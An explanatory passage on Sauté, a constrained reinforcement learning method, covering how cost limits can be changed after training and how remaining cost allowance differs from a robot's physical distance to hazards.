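Sauté lets developers change the limit without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained pendulum policies with limits drawn at random between 5 and 100, then tested them at 40 and 80. These policies followed the new limits with fewer outliers than policies trained only at 60. A developer could therefore lower the limit after training and measure how much the reward falls with each reduction.

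### Allowance left and distance left

Sootla and colleagues describe the remaining allowance as a distance toward violating the constraint, but this distance is in units of cost and doesn't measure how far the robot is from a hazard. A robot may have 20 unsafe steps left while standing in the middle of a hazard, or none left while a meter from the nearest one.

A stricter limit can still widen the physical gap indirectly. As in the earlier steering example, a robot that steers imprecisely has to aim farther from hazards to enter them less often.

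Under Sauté, the gap can also change during an episode. A robot may drive through a hazard when it has most of its allowance left, but go around the same hazard when its allowance covers only a few more unsafe steps.
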